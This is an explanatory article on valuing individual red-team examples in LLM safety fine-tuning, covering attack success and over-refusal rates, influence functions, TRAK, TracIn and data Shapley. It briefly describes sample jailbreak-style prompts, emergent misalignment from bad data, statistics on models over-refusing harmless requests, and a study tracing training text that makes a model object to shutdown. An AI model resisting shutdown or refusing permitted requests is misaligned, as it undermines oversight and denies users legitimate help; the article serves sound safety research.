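# Measuring the marginal safety value of individual adversarial training examples

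## What one training example can add to a model's safety

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn to produce text from a vast body of writing. Developers then train them further, partly so that they decline requests that could cause harm. For this training, developers collect *red-team examples*, each of which pairs a prompt written to elicit harmful output with the safe response the developer wants. Public safety datasets range from about a thousand pairs to more than 300,000, and the pairs are unlikely to all contribute equally. Researchers have proposed several ways to score an example's contribution, all based on how much safer the model is because that example was in its training data. This effect depends on many factors besides the example itself.

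### Red-team examples and safety fine-tuning

Red-team prompts vary in length and directness. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) selected a 17-word prompt in which a user asks whether their corporate fraud will escape justice and which legal loopholes would help. Another prompt in the same pool is 212 words long. Its writer poses as a machine-learning expert and hides a request to justify violent protests in background about socioeconomic data. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets. Some write prompts from scratch, while others repurpose existing collections or draw on people's real conversations with models.

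The safe response in a training example can come from the model itself. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) gave 5,000 adversarial prompts to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that already had some safety training, and sampled 64 answers to each. Three classifiers voted on whether each answer was harmful. The researchers kept the 2,388 prompts that produced both harmful and harmless answers, and paired each with one of the model's harmless answers.

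*Safety fine-tuning* is further training on examples of safe behaviour, including refusals. For each pair of prompt and safe response, the training program computes the probability the model assigns to each piece of the response, given the prompt and the preceding pieces. It then adjusts the model's weights to make that response more likely. The developer hopes that the change carries over to harmful prompts outside the training set. Early adversarial training concerned image classifiers, and the training program generated slightly altered pictures during training. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers of language models use supervised fine-tuning on labelled demonstrations and reinforcement learning on malicious prompts.

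The model learns the response, so any safety value comes from the prompt and response together. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares different responses in safety fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B. After fine-tuning on 256 safety examples whose responses contained only a refusal statement, the model complied with 48% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which are hand-written safe questions containing alarming words. It complied with 71% when the responses gave only the rationale. Compliance with harmful prompts was at most 6% in both cases.

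### Attack success and over-refusal

The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of adversarial test prompts to which a model gives a harmful answer. Researchers seldom have people judge which answers are harmful. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 39 used specialised classifiers and 35 used a language model as judge, with some overlap. Only 13 used human annotation.

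The opposite failure is *over-refusal*, in which a model refuses harmless requests that only look harmful. One of Li and colleagues' test questions comes from a board-game player who asks how to obliterate an entire city and win the round. Definitions vary a little. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) counts partial as well as full refusals of safe prompts, so a developer who counts only full refusals will report a lower rate.

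Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model on half of their eligible red-team prompts. Attack success on WildJailbreak, a large public collection of adversarial prompts, fell from 11.5% to between 2% and 3%, but refusal of harmless prompts phrased like jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety training) rose from 20–22% to 74–84%. Fine-tuning on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts raised this refusal rate by only 8 to 10 percentage points, so most of the increase came from the red-team examples.

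### Marginal value

Let S be a set of training examples and v(S) the safety of the model after training on S. The *marginal value* of an example i to that set is

v(S with i) − v(S).

Suppose a model's safety score is the number of adversarial test prompts, out of 100, that it answers safely. Before any safety fine-tuning, the model scores 40. After training on a single example, a role-play request for a forged passport paired with a refusal, it scores 50, so the example's marginal value to the empty set is 10. Now suppose the developer already has a thousand other examples, many of them about forgery, and the model trained on them scores 97 with or without the passport example. The example's marginal value to that set is 0.

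The value of example i depends on five choices. If a study doesn't state all five, the value it reports is hard to reuse.

How much an example adds depends on the rest of the training set, as in the passport example. In a preliminary experiment, Li and colleagues raised the number of safety examples from 600 to 800, and the unsafe rate on 2,000 test prompts fell from 2.75% to 1.85%. Going from 1,600 to 1,800 left it at 0.70%. The kind of examples in the rest of the set also matters. Gupta and colleagues compared the hardest half of their prompts with a random half on a 3-billion-parameter model. When the training set held only red-team examples, the two halves gave almost the same attack success rate, 1.1% and 0.9%. When the researchers alternated the same examples with harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, the hardest half gave 3.4% and the random half 6.8%. In the first case, attack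 success was already as low as it could go, so the choice of examples made little difference.

Wan and colleagues ran eight evaluators on identical outputs of two Llama models under one attack. Reported attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two evaluators ranked the models' vulnerability in opposite order, partly because evaluators define harm differently. For example, one model, asked for fake news, wrote an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla. A method that checks for refusal phrases counts this as a successful attack, while a human annotator may see no plausible harm. A training example that taught the model to answer this way would have positive value under that annotator's criterion but none under phrase matching.

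*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate specific to a distribution of harmful requests, a criterion of success and a set of attack conditions, so changing the test prompts can change the quantity being estimated. *AutoRed* (2025) illustrates this. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 2,000 generated red-team prompts markedly improved safety on test prompts of the same style. It also cut attack success by 25.2% on a second benchmark but barely changed results on a third, so an average over all three would not describe any of them well.

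Learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the data determine how far any example can move the weights. Before comparing ways of selecting 1,200 examples, Li and colleagues searched 108 combinations of these settings and chose one that neither overfitted nor underfitted and that "clearly highlights the differences in the data". This is sensible experimental design, but it implies that the same examples would have looked more alike under other settings.

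The random seed typically fixes the order in which the model sees the training examples, along with any other random draws. Two runs on the same data with different seeds can therefore produce slightly different models, which is a problem when the effect being measured is tiny. When Li and colleagues went from 600 to 800 examples, the number of unsafe answers changed by 18 out of 2,000, or less than a tenth of an answer per added example. A single pair of runs is unlikely to detect an effect that small.

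### Leave-one-out value and the retraining test

One natural way to settle the first choice is to take the developer's whole dataset, D, as the set. The *leave-one-out value* of i is the change in the safety measure when the developer removes i from D and retrains:

v(D) − v(D without i).

*Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) calls retraining a model without one example the "most direct and conceptually faithful approach" to valuing data. However, *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) points out that the remaining data and the noise of training often obscure the effect of one omission. The remedy is to repeat the retraining. *LoRIF* (2026) removed 50 examples, one at a time, from a set of 1,024 and retrained GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters. It did this with 50 different seeds and averaged the results, which took 2,550 training runs. The experiment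 measured how well the model predicted text, not how safe it was, and the model was very small by current standards.

Since nobody can do this for every example in a large safety dataset, researchers use a score that takes less compute and check it on groups of examples. In a *retraining test*, they remove, add or change the examples that the score selects, train again, and compare the result with what happens when they treat randomly chosen examples the same way. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) run a careful version of this test in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They rank the fine-tuning data by a gradient-based estimate of each example's influence on a behaviour and take 2.5% of the data from either end of the ranking. They delete those examples, double their weight, or replace their responses. Every run starts from the same base model and presents the data in the same order. They check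 whether the behaviour moved in the predicted direction, and whether it moved further than with matched random examples.

The comparison with random deletion matters most. Deleting data usually also shortens training, so a model can change for reasons unrelated to which examples were removed. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) describes an experiment on the open model OLMo 3 in which researchers removed the 10% or 25% of fine-tuning documents that several attribution methods ranked highest for each of seven behaviours. For six of the seven, this did no better than removing random documents. Without the random runs, any drop in a behaviour could have looked like evidence that the ranking worked.

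### Damage, improvement and redundancy

Studies of training data and safety often run together three questions that need separate evidence.

Much of the work on which examples damage safety concerns emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on narrow bad data such as incorrect medical advice. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that removing 20% of the bad examples can lower the rate of misaligned answers by 5 percentage points or raise it by 10, depending on which examples are removed. An example that looks bad to a reader can therefore keep the misalignment rate lower when the other examples are worse.

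A developer deciding which red-team prompts to write more of needs to know which examples improve safety. Gupta and colleagues' comparison of the hardest half with a random half is relevant only to large groups of examples, and it doesn't give a value for any single prompt.

Whether a developer can drop an example without loss depends on its redundancy, the degree to which other examples teach the same behaviour. A redundant example may be excellent, but its leave-one-out value is near zero because the other examples still teach the behaviour when it is removed. Exact duplicates are the extreme case. A developer who drops every example with a near-zero value may therefore remove all the examples that teach a behaviour and lose it altogether.

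A method's success on one question is weak evidence that it will succeed on the others. A score that reliably ranks poisoned examples last could still rank the thousands of sound refusals above them in arbitrary order. A retraining test that deletes the lowest-ranked examples would not reveal this.

### Why a useful refusal can have negative value

Whether an example improves or damages safety can also depend on how safety is measured. A model that refuses every prompt is useless, but its attack success rate is zero, as Gupta and colleagues note. Yet most jailbreaking studies equate safety with refusing harmful prompts, according to Chouldechova and colleagues. Training on refusals leads fairly directly to over-refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes over-refusal to a broad refusal boundary, which can include harmless requests that share trigger words with harmful ones.

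Suppose a developer weights attack success and over-refusal equally, defining v as minus the sum of the two rates. When Gupta and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on the hardest half of the examples (1,194), attack success fell by 9.4 points (from 11.5% to 2.1%), but refusal of harmless jailbreak-like prompts rose by 61.4 points (from 22.4% to 83.8%). By this measure, the set is worth −52 points. If the developer adds the examples one at a time, their marginal values sum to −52, so some must be negative whatever the order. On average, each example lowered attack success by about 0.008 points and raised over-refusal by about 0.05.

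Giving harmful answers and needless refusals equal weight is debatable. The set's benefit equals its harm if preventing one harmful answer is worth about six and a half needless refusals, and a developer worried about biological weapons might gladly accept that trade-off. The calculation also assumes that the two kinds of prompt are equally common, which they probably are not in ordinary use.

When Gupta and colleagues added harmless prompts to the same 1,194 red-team examples, attack success rose from 2.1% to 5.1%. By that measure alone, the harmless prompts have negative value as a group. But they also cut refusal of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks from 83.8% to 49.0%, and under the combined measure they are worth nearly 32 points.

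## How influence functions estimate the effect of an example

Finding a leave-one-out value takes at least one new training run per example. An *influence score* estimates the same kind of effect from a model the developer has already trained. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s and 1980s to study how single observations change a fitted model, and Koh and Liang (2017) adapted them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

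### From a small change in weight to a score

Training adjusts a model's parameters (its weights) to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training data. For a red-team example, the loss is the negative log-probability of the safe response given the prompt. The *gradient* of the loss lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. The *Hessian* lists how fast the gradient changes as the parameters change, so it describes the curvature of the loss. The higher the curvature, the less the parameters can move before the loss rises substantially.

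Let θ stand for all the parameters, L(z, θ) for the loss on example z, and J(θ) for the average loss over N training examples. Suppose training has found the parameters θ* at which J is lowest. Koh and Liang give one example a little extra weight, ε, so that training now minimises

J(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

At the old minimum, the gradient of J was zero. At the new one, the gradient of the whole sum must be zero. If the parameters have moved by a small amount Δ, the gradient of J has changed from zero to about HΔ, where H is the Hessian. The extra term contributes ε∇L(z, θ*), where ∇ means "the gradient of". The two must cancel, so

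Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*).

Multiplying by H⁻¹, the inverse of the Hessian, is the many-parameter version of dividing by the curvature.

The last step turns this movement into a change in something the developer cares about, such as the log-probability of a refusal. This quantity, f(θ), is the *attribution target*. By the chain rule, a small movement Δ changes f by the dot product of ∇f and Δ (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results). Dividing by ε gives the influence score:

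I(z) = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

Removing an example is the same as setting ε to −1/N, so the estimated leave-one-out value is I(z)/N. The meaning of the sign depends on the target. Koh and Liang used the loss on a test example, so a helpful training example has a negative score. Luo and colleagues used the log-likelihood of the behaviour they were studying, so an example that should strengthen it has a positive score.

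### An example with one parameter

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, the strength of its tendency to refuse. The loss on each training example is ½(θ − a)², where a is the value of θ that fits the example best. Three red-team examples have a = 5, 4 and 3, and one harmless request with a helpful answer has a = 0. The average loss is lowest at the mean of these values, θ = 3. The gradients θ − a are then −2, −1, 0 and 3, and the Hessian is 1. If the target is θ itself, its gradient is 1, and the four scores are 2, 1, 0 and −3.

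The first score implies that removing that example would lower θ by 2/4, to 2.5. Retraining on the other three examples gives 2.33. The estimated change has the right sign but is too small, because one example in four is a large part of the data. With a thousand examples, the same calculation would underestimate the change by about 0.1%.

The scores add up to zero because the gradients of the training examples cancel out at a minimum of the average loss. If the developer drops the harmless request, θ settles at 4 and the red-team examples score 1, 0 and −1. The last one favours refusal, but its score is now negative because the others favour refusal more strongly. A low rank is therefore weak evidence that a refusal is bad.

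With more than one parameter, curvature affects the ranking of examples. Suppose the target rises equally with two parameters, and the curvature is 10 along the first and 1 along the second. One example has a gradient of −1 on the first parameter only, and another has the same gradient on the second only. Their scores are 0.1 and 1. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. If moving the parameters along some direction would sharply raise the loss on many existing refusals, one more refusal with a gradient along that direction gets a low score, much as a redundant example has a low leave-one-out value.

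### Approximating the curvature with EK-FAC

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so inverting it exactly is infeasible for a language model. Researchers can limit how often they need the inverse by multiplying it by the target's gradient once, then taking the dot product of the result with each training example's gradient.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, did this for models with up to 52 billion parameters by using EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). They first replaced the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, G, which is computed as if the network's outputs were linear in its parameters near the trained model and never has negative curvature. They then ignored interactions between layers. Within a layer, each token's gradient is the product of the layer's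 inputs and an error signal at its outputs. By assuming that these are independent, they could build the layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices, one for the inputs and one for the error signals.

These two matrices determine a set of directions in parameter space. The "eigenvalue correction" is to measure the curvature along each direction again, using gradients sampled from the model. Inverting the matrix then only requires adding a small constant λ, called *damping*, to each curvature so that none is too close to zero, and dividing by the results.

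Grosse and colleagues studied pretrained models and covered only the MLP layers, which process each token separately. They left out the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. Luo and colleagues later applied EK-FAC to fine-tuning data, including a test on safety refusal.

### Comparing gradients without curvature

A cheaper approach leaves out the Hessian altogether. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced TracIn, which follows the training run itself. Whenever a training step uses example z, the parameters move by −η∇L(z, θ), where η is the learning rate. The loss on a test example z′ therefore falls by about

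η ∇L(z′, θ) · ∇L(z, θ).

The TracIn score is the sum of these amounts over all the steps that used z. It is positive when the two gradients mostly point the same way. In a small handwritten-digit classifier, the estimate for each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change in loss. Saving the parameters from every step is impractical, so the usual version uses a few checkpoints.

If training uses one example at a time, the exact changes in test loss at each step add up to the total fall in test loss over the run, whereas influence scores calculated at a minimum of the training loss add up to zero. In the one-parameter model, suppose θ starts at 0. Until it passes 3, all three red-team examples get credit for raising it, including the one that later has a negative influence score. TracIn is therefore better suited to finding which examples taught the model to refuse than to deciding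 which ones a developer could drop, since it gives credit to every copy of a duplicated example.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, which looked for examples that damage safety, describes an even simpler score alongside EK-FAC. This score is the cosine similarity between gradients from the last checkpoint only, which is their dot product after both are scaled to length one.

Leaving out curvature can change which examples seem helpful. When Koh and Liang left it out for a classifier that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, although many made that test image harder to recognise. In a safety dataset, the corresponding mistake would be to rate every refusal as helpful because all refusals look alike.

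### Random projection in LESS and TRAK

A gradient has one entry for each of the model's trainable parameters, so thousands of them are hard to store. Multiplying every gradient by the same random matrix produces much shorter lists of numbers. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, this approximately preserves the dot products between gradients with high probability, provided the lists aren't too short.

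*LESS* (2024) uses random projection to select fine-tuning data for a chosen skill. The developer first trains the model briefly with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. At each checkpoint, the developer computes the gradient for each target example and the update that the Adam optimiser would make for each training example. Adam rescales each parameter's step using averages of past gradients, so its update can point in a different direction from the gradient. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) describes the final score as the cosine similarity between the projected gradient and the projected update, weighted and summed over the checkpoints.

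LESS uses cosine similarity because raw dot products heavily favoured short training examples. In safety data, where a refusal may be a single sentence, that bias could move short refusals up the ranking just because of their length.

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, keep some information about curvature. They treat the model near its trained parameters as a linear model whose inputs are projected gradients. If φ is the projected gradient of the target, φᵢ that of training example i, and Φ the table of projected gradients for all training examples, the basic score is

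φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ(1 − pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to the example's correct answer. The matrix ΦᵀΦ has only as many rows as there are projected dimensions, so inverting it is easy. Park and colleagues average the result over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data. This smooths out differences between random seeds and helps with duplicated examples.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses TRAK's errors mathematically. Treating the model as linear introduces substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. Projecting to too few dimensions can hide the influential examples. But the proofs cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, and fine-tuned language models nearly always have far more parameters than examples.

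### How fine-tuning breaks the assumptions

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum, that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it, and that the change in the example's weight is small.

Fine-tuning often stops after one or a few passes over the data, partly to avoid overfitting. The gradient of the average loss is then not zero, so the first step of the derivation fails. A model with more parameters than examples can usually fit them in many ways, so the Hessian has directions with no curvature and cannot be inverted. Some directions can have negative curvature, which would reverse the sign of a score. In the one-parameter example, a curvature of −1 would turn the score of 2 into −2. For these reasons, *Steering by Influence* (2026) treats the original formula as undefined for modern networks.

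Damping makes the calculation possible, but the result depends partly on a constant the researcher picks. In a direction with zero curvature, a damping of 0.01 multiplies the gradient by 100, and a damping of 0.1 multiplies it by 10.

Deleting a fifth of the dataset is a large change in weight, unlike removing one example in a thousand. Park and colleagues point out that influence functions rely on the implicit assumption that the effect of removing a group equals the sum of the individual effects. Redundant examples break this assumption, since each can score near zero even though the model would lose the behaviour if they were all removed.

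Koh and Liang found that influence scores could still predict the effect of removing a training image when the network had not converged and its Hessian needed damping. For the 100 most influential images, the predicted and actual changes in test loss had a correlation of 0.86. But the network had only 2,616 parameters, and they measured the actual changes by continuing training from the trained parameters without the image. A developer retraining a language model without an example would have a much larger network and would restart fine-tuning from the original checkpoint.

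Li, Zhao and colleagues are much more pessimistic about influence functions for language models in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). They blame the scores' poor performance on errors in approximating the inverse Hessian and on uncertain convergence during fine-tuning. Their more basic objection is that changes in parameters don't necessarily correspond to changes in behaviour. The chain rule translates parameter changes into changes in the target, so how strong this objection is depends a good deal on how well the target represents the behaviour.

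### The proximal Bregman response

If the assumptions fail, it is unclear what a damped influence score estimates. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) argue in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that in neural networks the score closely approximates a well-defined quantity other than the result of leave-one-out retraining.

They start from the trained parameters θˢ, whether or not training has converged, and look for new parameters that minimise

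D(θ, θˢ) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

The first term, D, uses an average Bregman divergence to measure how far the model's outputs on the training data have moved from those of the trained model. For the usual language-model loss, minimizing D amounts to training the model with its own earlier predictions as labels. The second term rewards a higher loss on example z, as if the model were forgetting it. The last term keeps the parameters close to their trained values.

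The *proximal Bregman response function* gives the minimising parameters as a function of ε. When ε is zero, the trained parameters are the minimiser, so the definition does not assume that training converged. The function's slope at ε = 0 is (G + λI)⁻¹∇L(z, θˢ), where I is the identity matrix. EK-FAC approximates this damped Gauss–Newton calculation.

Bae and colleagues identify five reasons why influence estimates differ from the results of leave-one-out retraining. Three dominated in most of their neural networks. First, retraining starts from the initial parameters, while the influence calculation starts from the trained ones. Second, the influence calculation uses damping, which keeps the parameters close to their trained values. Third, if training stopped early, further training improves the model on all the data, whichever example is removed. This third effect was the largest in their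 small transformer language model. The other two sources, the linear approximation and the inexact inverse, mattered much less.

They also removed randomly chosen examples from the training data of five networks that classify handwritten digits. The correlation between the influence estimates and the change in test loss after retraining from the original parameters ranged from −0.55 to 0.45, depending on the network. The correlation between the estimates and the proximal Bregman response ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. They tested only 20 removals per network, and the effect of one example is so small that training noise may explain some of the poor match with retraining. These limitations cast less doubt on the good match with the proximal Bregman response.

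Bae and colleagues consider this fairly good news, because they see the effect of extra training as a nuisance and argue that the proximal response is enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. But a developer deciding whether to keep a red-team example in the next training run does care about the effect of retraining. The proximal response penalises changes in the model's outputs on the rest of the training data, so it cannot show how an early example altered what the model learned from later ones. Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss large reorganisations inside a model, and they validated EK-FAC only against the proximal response.

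Such a score can still predict the effect of removing a group of examples and retraining when the group is large. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used EK-FAC to find sentences that support 15 grammatical patterns in small language models, excluding direct instances of each pattern. For each pattern, they removed the 60,000 highest-ranked sentences, about 2.5% of the data, and retrained from scratch. In every case, accuracy on the pattern fell further than when they removed matched random sentences, by a median of about 12 percentage points. These models had about 67 million parameters and trained for 40 passes over the data, so the result may not apply to a short round of safety fine-tuning. It also doesn't show that the scores rank individual sentences accurately.

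*Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) extends the proximal response to groups of examples by changing the weight of all their members together. However, Bae and colleagues found that the error of the linear approximation rises sharply as the share of removed examples grows.

### Choosing an attribution target

Attack success, the measure developers usually report, can't serve directly as the target f. A judge labels each answer harmful or safe, and a tiny change in the parameters usually changes neither the answer nor its label. The gradient is then zero, and it is undefined where the label flips. Dai and colleagues had the same problem with accuracy on grammar tests. They replaced accuracy with a smooth function of the difference in log-probability between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentence, which gives little weight to pairs the model already gets right with confidence.

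Koh and Liang showed that a smooth substitute can work well. One of their classifiers used a loss with a sharp corner, and scores computed from a smoothed version had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in the original loss. But they could make the smoothed loss as close to the original as they liked, whereas the substitutes for attack success are less closely related to what they replace.

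The simplest target is the log-probability of a fixed refusal phrase, such as "I can't help with that", after a harmful prompt. Grosse and colleagues used the general form, the log-probability of a chosen completion. A fixed phrase misses refusals phrased differently, and it counts an answer that opens with the phrase and then complies as a refusal. Changes in log-probability also don't match changes in behavior well. Raising the phrase's probability from 0.0001% to 0.01% adds 4.6 to the log-probability, though the model will still almost never say it. Raising it from 40% to 60% adds only 0.4 but changes what the model usually does.

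The exact words of the target can also affect which examples rank highly. Grosse and colleagues looked for training text that made a model more likely to object to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 sequences shared short strings of words with the target but little of its meaning. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequences were related to the target by theme.

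Averaging over many refusal responses makes the target less dependent on one phrase. Luo and colleagues used the average log-likelihood per token over a set of held-out queries and responses. In their main experiments, the queries were 300 questions that the model should decline to answer because no reliable answer exists. They built a similar target for safety refusal. However, the first few words of a response largely decide whether the model refuses, and in a 50-token refusal they make up a small part of the average. The model predicts the remaining words given the start of the refusal, so their likelihood measures how well it continues a refusal and is only weak evidence of whether it would begin one.

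Like attack success, a target made only of harmful prompts does not measure over-refusal. One of Luo and colleagues' interventions made the model refuse more harmless prompts, which they suspect happened because their safety target was broad. A developer could subtract the likelihood of refusing a set of harmless prompts from the target, but would then have to decide how much weight to give each term.

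*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* describes a target that is closer to what a judge measures. The researchers sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions, and a judge model scored each answer from 0 to 9. They subtracted the question's mean score from each answer's score and used the result to weight the gradient of that answer's log-probability. This works because the probability of sampling a harmful answer varies smoothly with the parameters, even though a single verdict doesn't.

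The method depends on sampling both good and bad answers. If all ten answers to a question get the same score, the centred weights are all zero and the question contributes nothing. The researchers studied models they had deliberately made misaligned, so harmful answers were plentiful. Suppose a developer applies the method to a model with an attack success rate of 2% on every test prompt, using a judge that labels answers only as harmful or safe. All ten answers would be safe for about 82% of the prompts. The ranking would depend entirely on the other 18%, including any mistakes the judge made on them.

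### Examples the model already fits

Whatever the target, the score also depends on the example's own gradient, which shrinks as the model learns the example. In TRAK, the factor 1 − pᵢ reflects this shrinkage. If the model gives a safe response a probability of 5% before fine-tuning and 99% afterwards, the factor falls from 0.95 to 0.01, treating the response as a single answer for simplicity. A score computed at the end of training can therefore be very low for an example the model learned a lot from. Dividing by the curvature can offset some of this drop, because an example that the model fits well also adds little curvature, but damping limits how much.

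In the one-parameter model, suppose the training set contains ten examples that all prefer 3. Training moves θ from 0 to 3, where every gradient and every score is zero. These zeros are correct as leave-one-out estimates, because removing any one example changes nothing, but they can't be used to identify what moved the parameter.

The leave-one-out estimate can also be wrong for a one-of-a-kind example. A large model may fit an unusual red-team example almost perfectly, which leaves the example's gradient, and therefore its estimated influence, close to zero. But if the developer fine-tuned the original model again without that example, the model might never learn to refuse that kind of request.

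Koh and Liang note that training points with a high loss get more influence, so outliers can dominate. An ambiguous prompt, or one paired with the wrong response, may keep a high loss throughout fine-tuning and get a score of larger magnitude, positive or negative, than hundreds of sound refusals.

Cosine similarity removes the effect of gradient length, but it doesn't help when the gradient's direction has become mostly noise. Pruthi and colleagues warn that scores from the final model alone may be noisy for this reason. In their digit classifier, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training were closer to the full TracIn scores than those from the last checkpoint. They recommend using checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, which a developer has to save during training.

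## How data Shapley divides credit among examples

An influence score estimates the effect of an example on a model trained with all the others, so every copy of a duplicated example can score near zero. Shapley values avoid this by also counting the example's effect when it is added to smaller training sets. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. Ghorbani and Zou (2019) applied them to machine learning in *What is your data worth?*, treating the training examples as the participants and the model's performance as the proceeds.

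### Averaging over all orders

Suppose a developer shuffles n examples, adds them to an empty training set one at a time, and retrains the model after each addition. The change in safety when example i arrives is its marginal value to the examples that came before it. The *data Shapley value* of i, written φ(i), is the average of this change over all possible orders. In terms of sets,

φ(i) = (1/n) Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|).

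The sum runs over every set S of the other examples, including the empty set. |S| is the number of examples in S, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The formula therefore averages the marginal value of i over the sets of each size, then averages those results across sizes.

This formula is the only one that meets four conditions. An example that never changes the model's performance has a value of zero. Two examples that change performance by the same amount when added to any set of the other examples have the same value. If the performance measure is the sum of two measures, an example's value is the sum of its values under each. The values of all the examples add up to the total gain from training on the whole dataset.

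Ghorbani and Zou leave out the condition that the values add up to the total. They state that the other three conditions fix the formula up to a constant, and that leave-one-out values fail to meet them. Both statements are too strong, because *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) describes a family of *semivalues* that meet those three conditions, including leave-one-out. Leave-one-out values are not guaranteed to add up to the total.

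Because of the condition about sums, a developer can use the same training runs to compute one set of values for attack success and another for over-refusal, then combine them with any weights. The developer can later change how heavily harmful answers count relative to needless refusals without any new training.

### Three near-duplicates and one other example

Suppose a developer has four red-team examples. Three are near-duplicates, and any one of them is enough to teach the model to resist attack family A. The fourth teaches it to resist attack family B. Each family the model resists adds 50 points to a safety score that starts at 0, so training on all four examples gives a score of 100.

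Removing one near-duplicate leaves the score at 100, because the model still learns to block family A from the other two. Removing the family-B example lowers the score to 50. The leave-one-out value is therefore 0 for each near-duplicate and 50 for the family-B example, even though removing all three near-duplicates would also lower the score by 50 points.

There are 24 orders in which the developer could add the four examples. Each of the three near-duplicates adds 50 points in the 8 orders where it comes before the other two, and nothing in the remaining 16, so its Shapley value is 8 × 50 / 24, or about 16.7. The family-B example adds 50 points in every order, so its value is 50. The four values add up to 100.

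The formula gives the same result. A near-duplicate's marginal value to the empty set is 50. Its marginal value to a set of one other example is 50 if that is the family-B example and 0 if it is another near-duplicate, for an average of 16.7. Every larger set already contains a near-duplicate, so the remaining averages are 0. The mean of 50, 16.7, 0 and 0 is 16.7.

The near-duplicates' values add up to the 50 points that the developer would lose by deleting all three. Two of them have a combined value of 33.3, but deleting both loses no points as long as the third remains. Shapley values divide credit for what the full dataset achieved, and they can be poor predictions of a particular deletion's effect.

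Shapley values also give equal weight to every size of training set. With 1,000 examples, a tenth of the weight falls on sets of fewer than 100, which may be much smaller than any set the developer would use. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026) show in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* that, under their assumptions, an example's marginal value to a set of k others is roughly proportional to 1/k. Averaging over all sizes gives a Shapley value that shrinks like log(n)/n as the number of examples, n, grows, while the leave-one-out value shrinks like 1/n. For 1,000 examples, the Shapley value is about 7.5 times as large as the leave-one-out value. The analysis assumes that performance changes smoothly with the mix of data, so it doesn't cover cases like the one above, where a single example blocks a whole family of attacks.

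### Sampling orders and stopping early

An exact calculation requires a training run for every subset. Four examples have 16 subsets, and a thousand have about 10³⁰¹. Ghorbani and Zou instead sample random orders, record each example's marginal value in each order, and take the average. Late additions usually change the score little, so Ghorbani and Zou stop retraining once the score is within a chosen tolerance of the full dataset's score, and count the remaining marginal values in that order as zero. In the example above, an order that began with a near-duplicate and the family-B example would reach 100 after two additions, and the developer could skip the remaining training runs for that order.

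This truncation is riskier when the measure combines attack success with over-refusal. The score might rise past its final level as the model learns to refuse harmful prompts, then fall as it starts to refuse harmless ones. Truncation would stop when the score first reached its final level and miss the later decline.

Ghorbani and Zou mostly tested data Shapley as a way to find bad data. In three datasets with some wrong labels, they inspected examples from the lowest Shapley value to the highest and found the errors sooner than with leave-one-out values. On two of the three models, leave-one-out did about as well as inspecting examples at random.

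In one experiment, researchers computed data Shapley values for patients in a disease-prediction dataset, then trained a second model to predict a patient's value from the patient's features. They used this model to choose from a pool of 2,000 new patients. Adding those with the highest predicted values improved the disease model more than adding random patients. A developer could in principle use the same approach to decide which kinds of red-team prompts to write next. However, the approach needs reliable values to start with, and retraining a language model hundreds of times to estimate them is much harder than retraining a small disease classifier.

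### FreeShap

*Helpful or Harmful Data?* (Wang, Lin et al., 2024) avoids repeated fine-tuning with a method called FreeShap. FreeShap computes the gradients of the pretrained model's outputs once for every example, then takes dot products between them to build a table of how similar the examples are, called the *empirical neural tangent kernel*. To approximate fine-tuning on a subset, it takes the matching rows and columns and solves a regression problem. It still samples random orders, but adding an example now means solving another regression instead of fine-tuning again.

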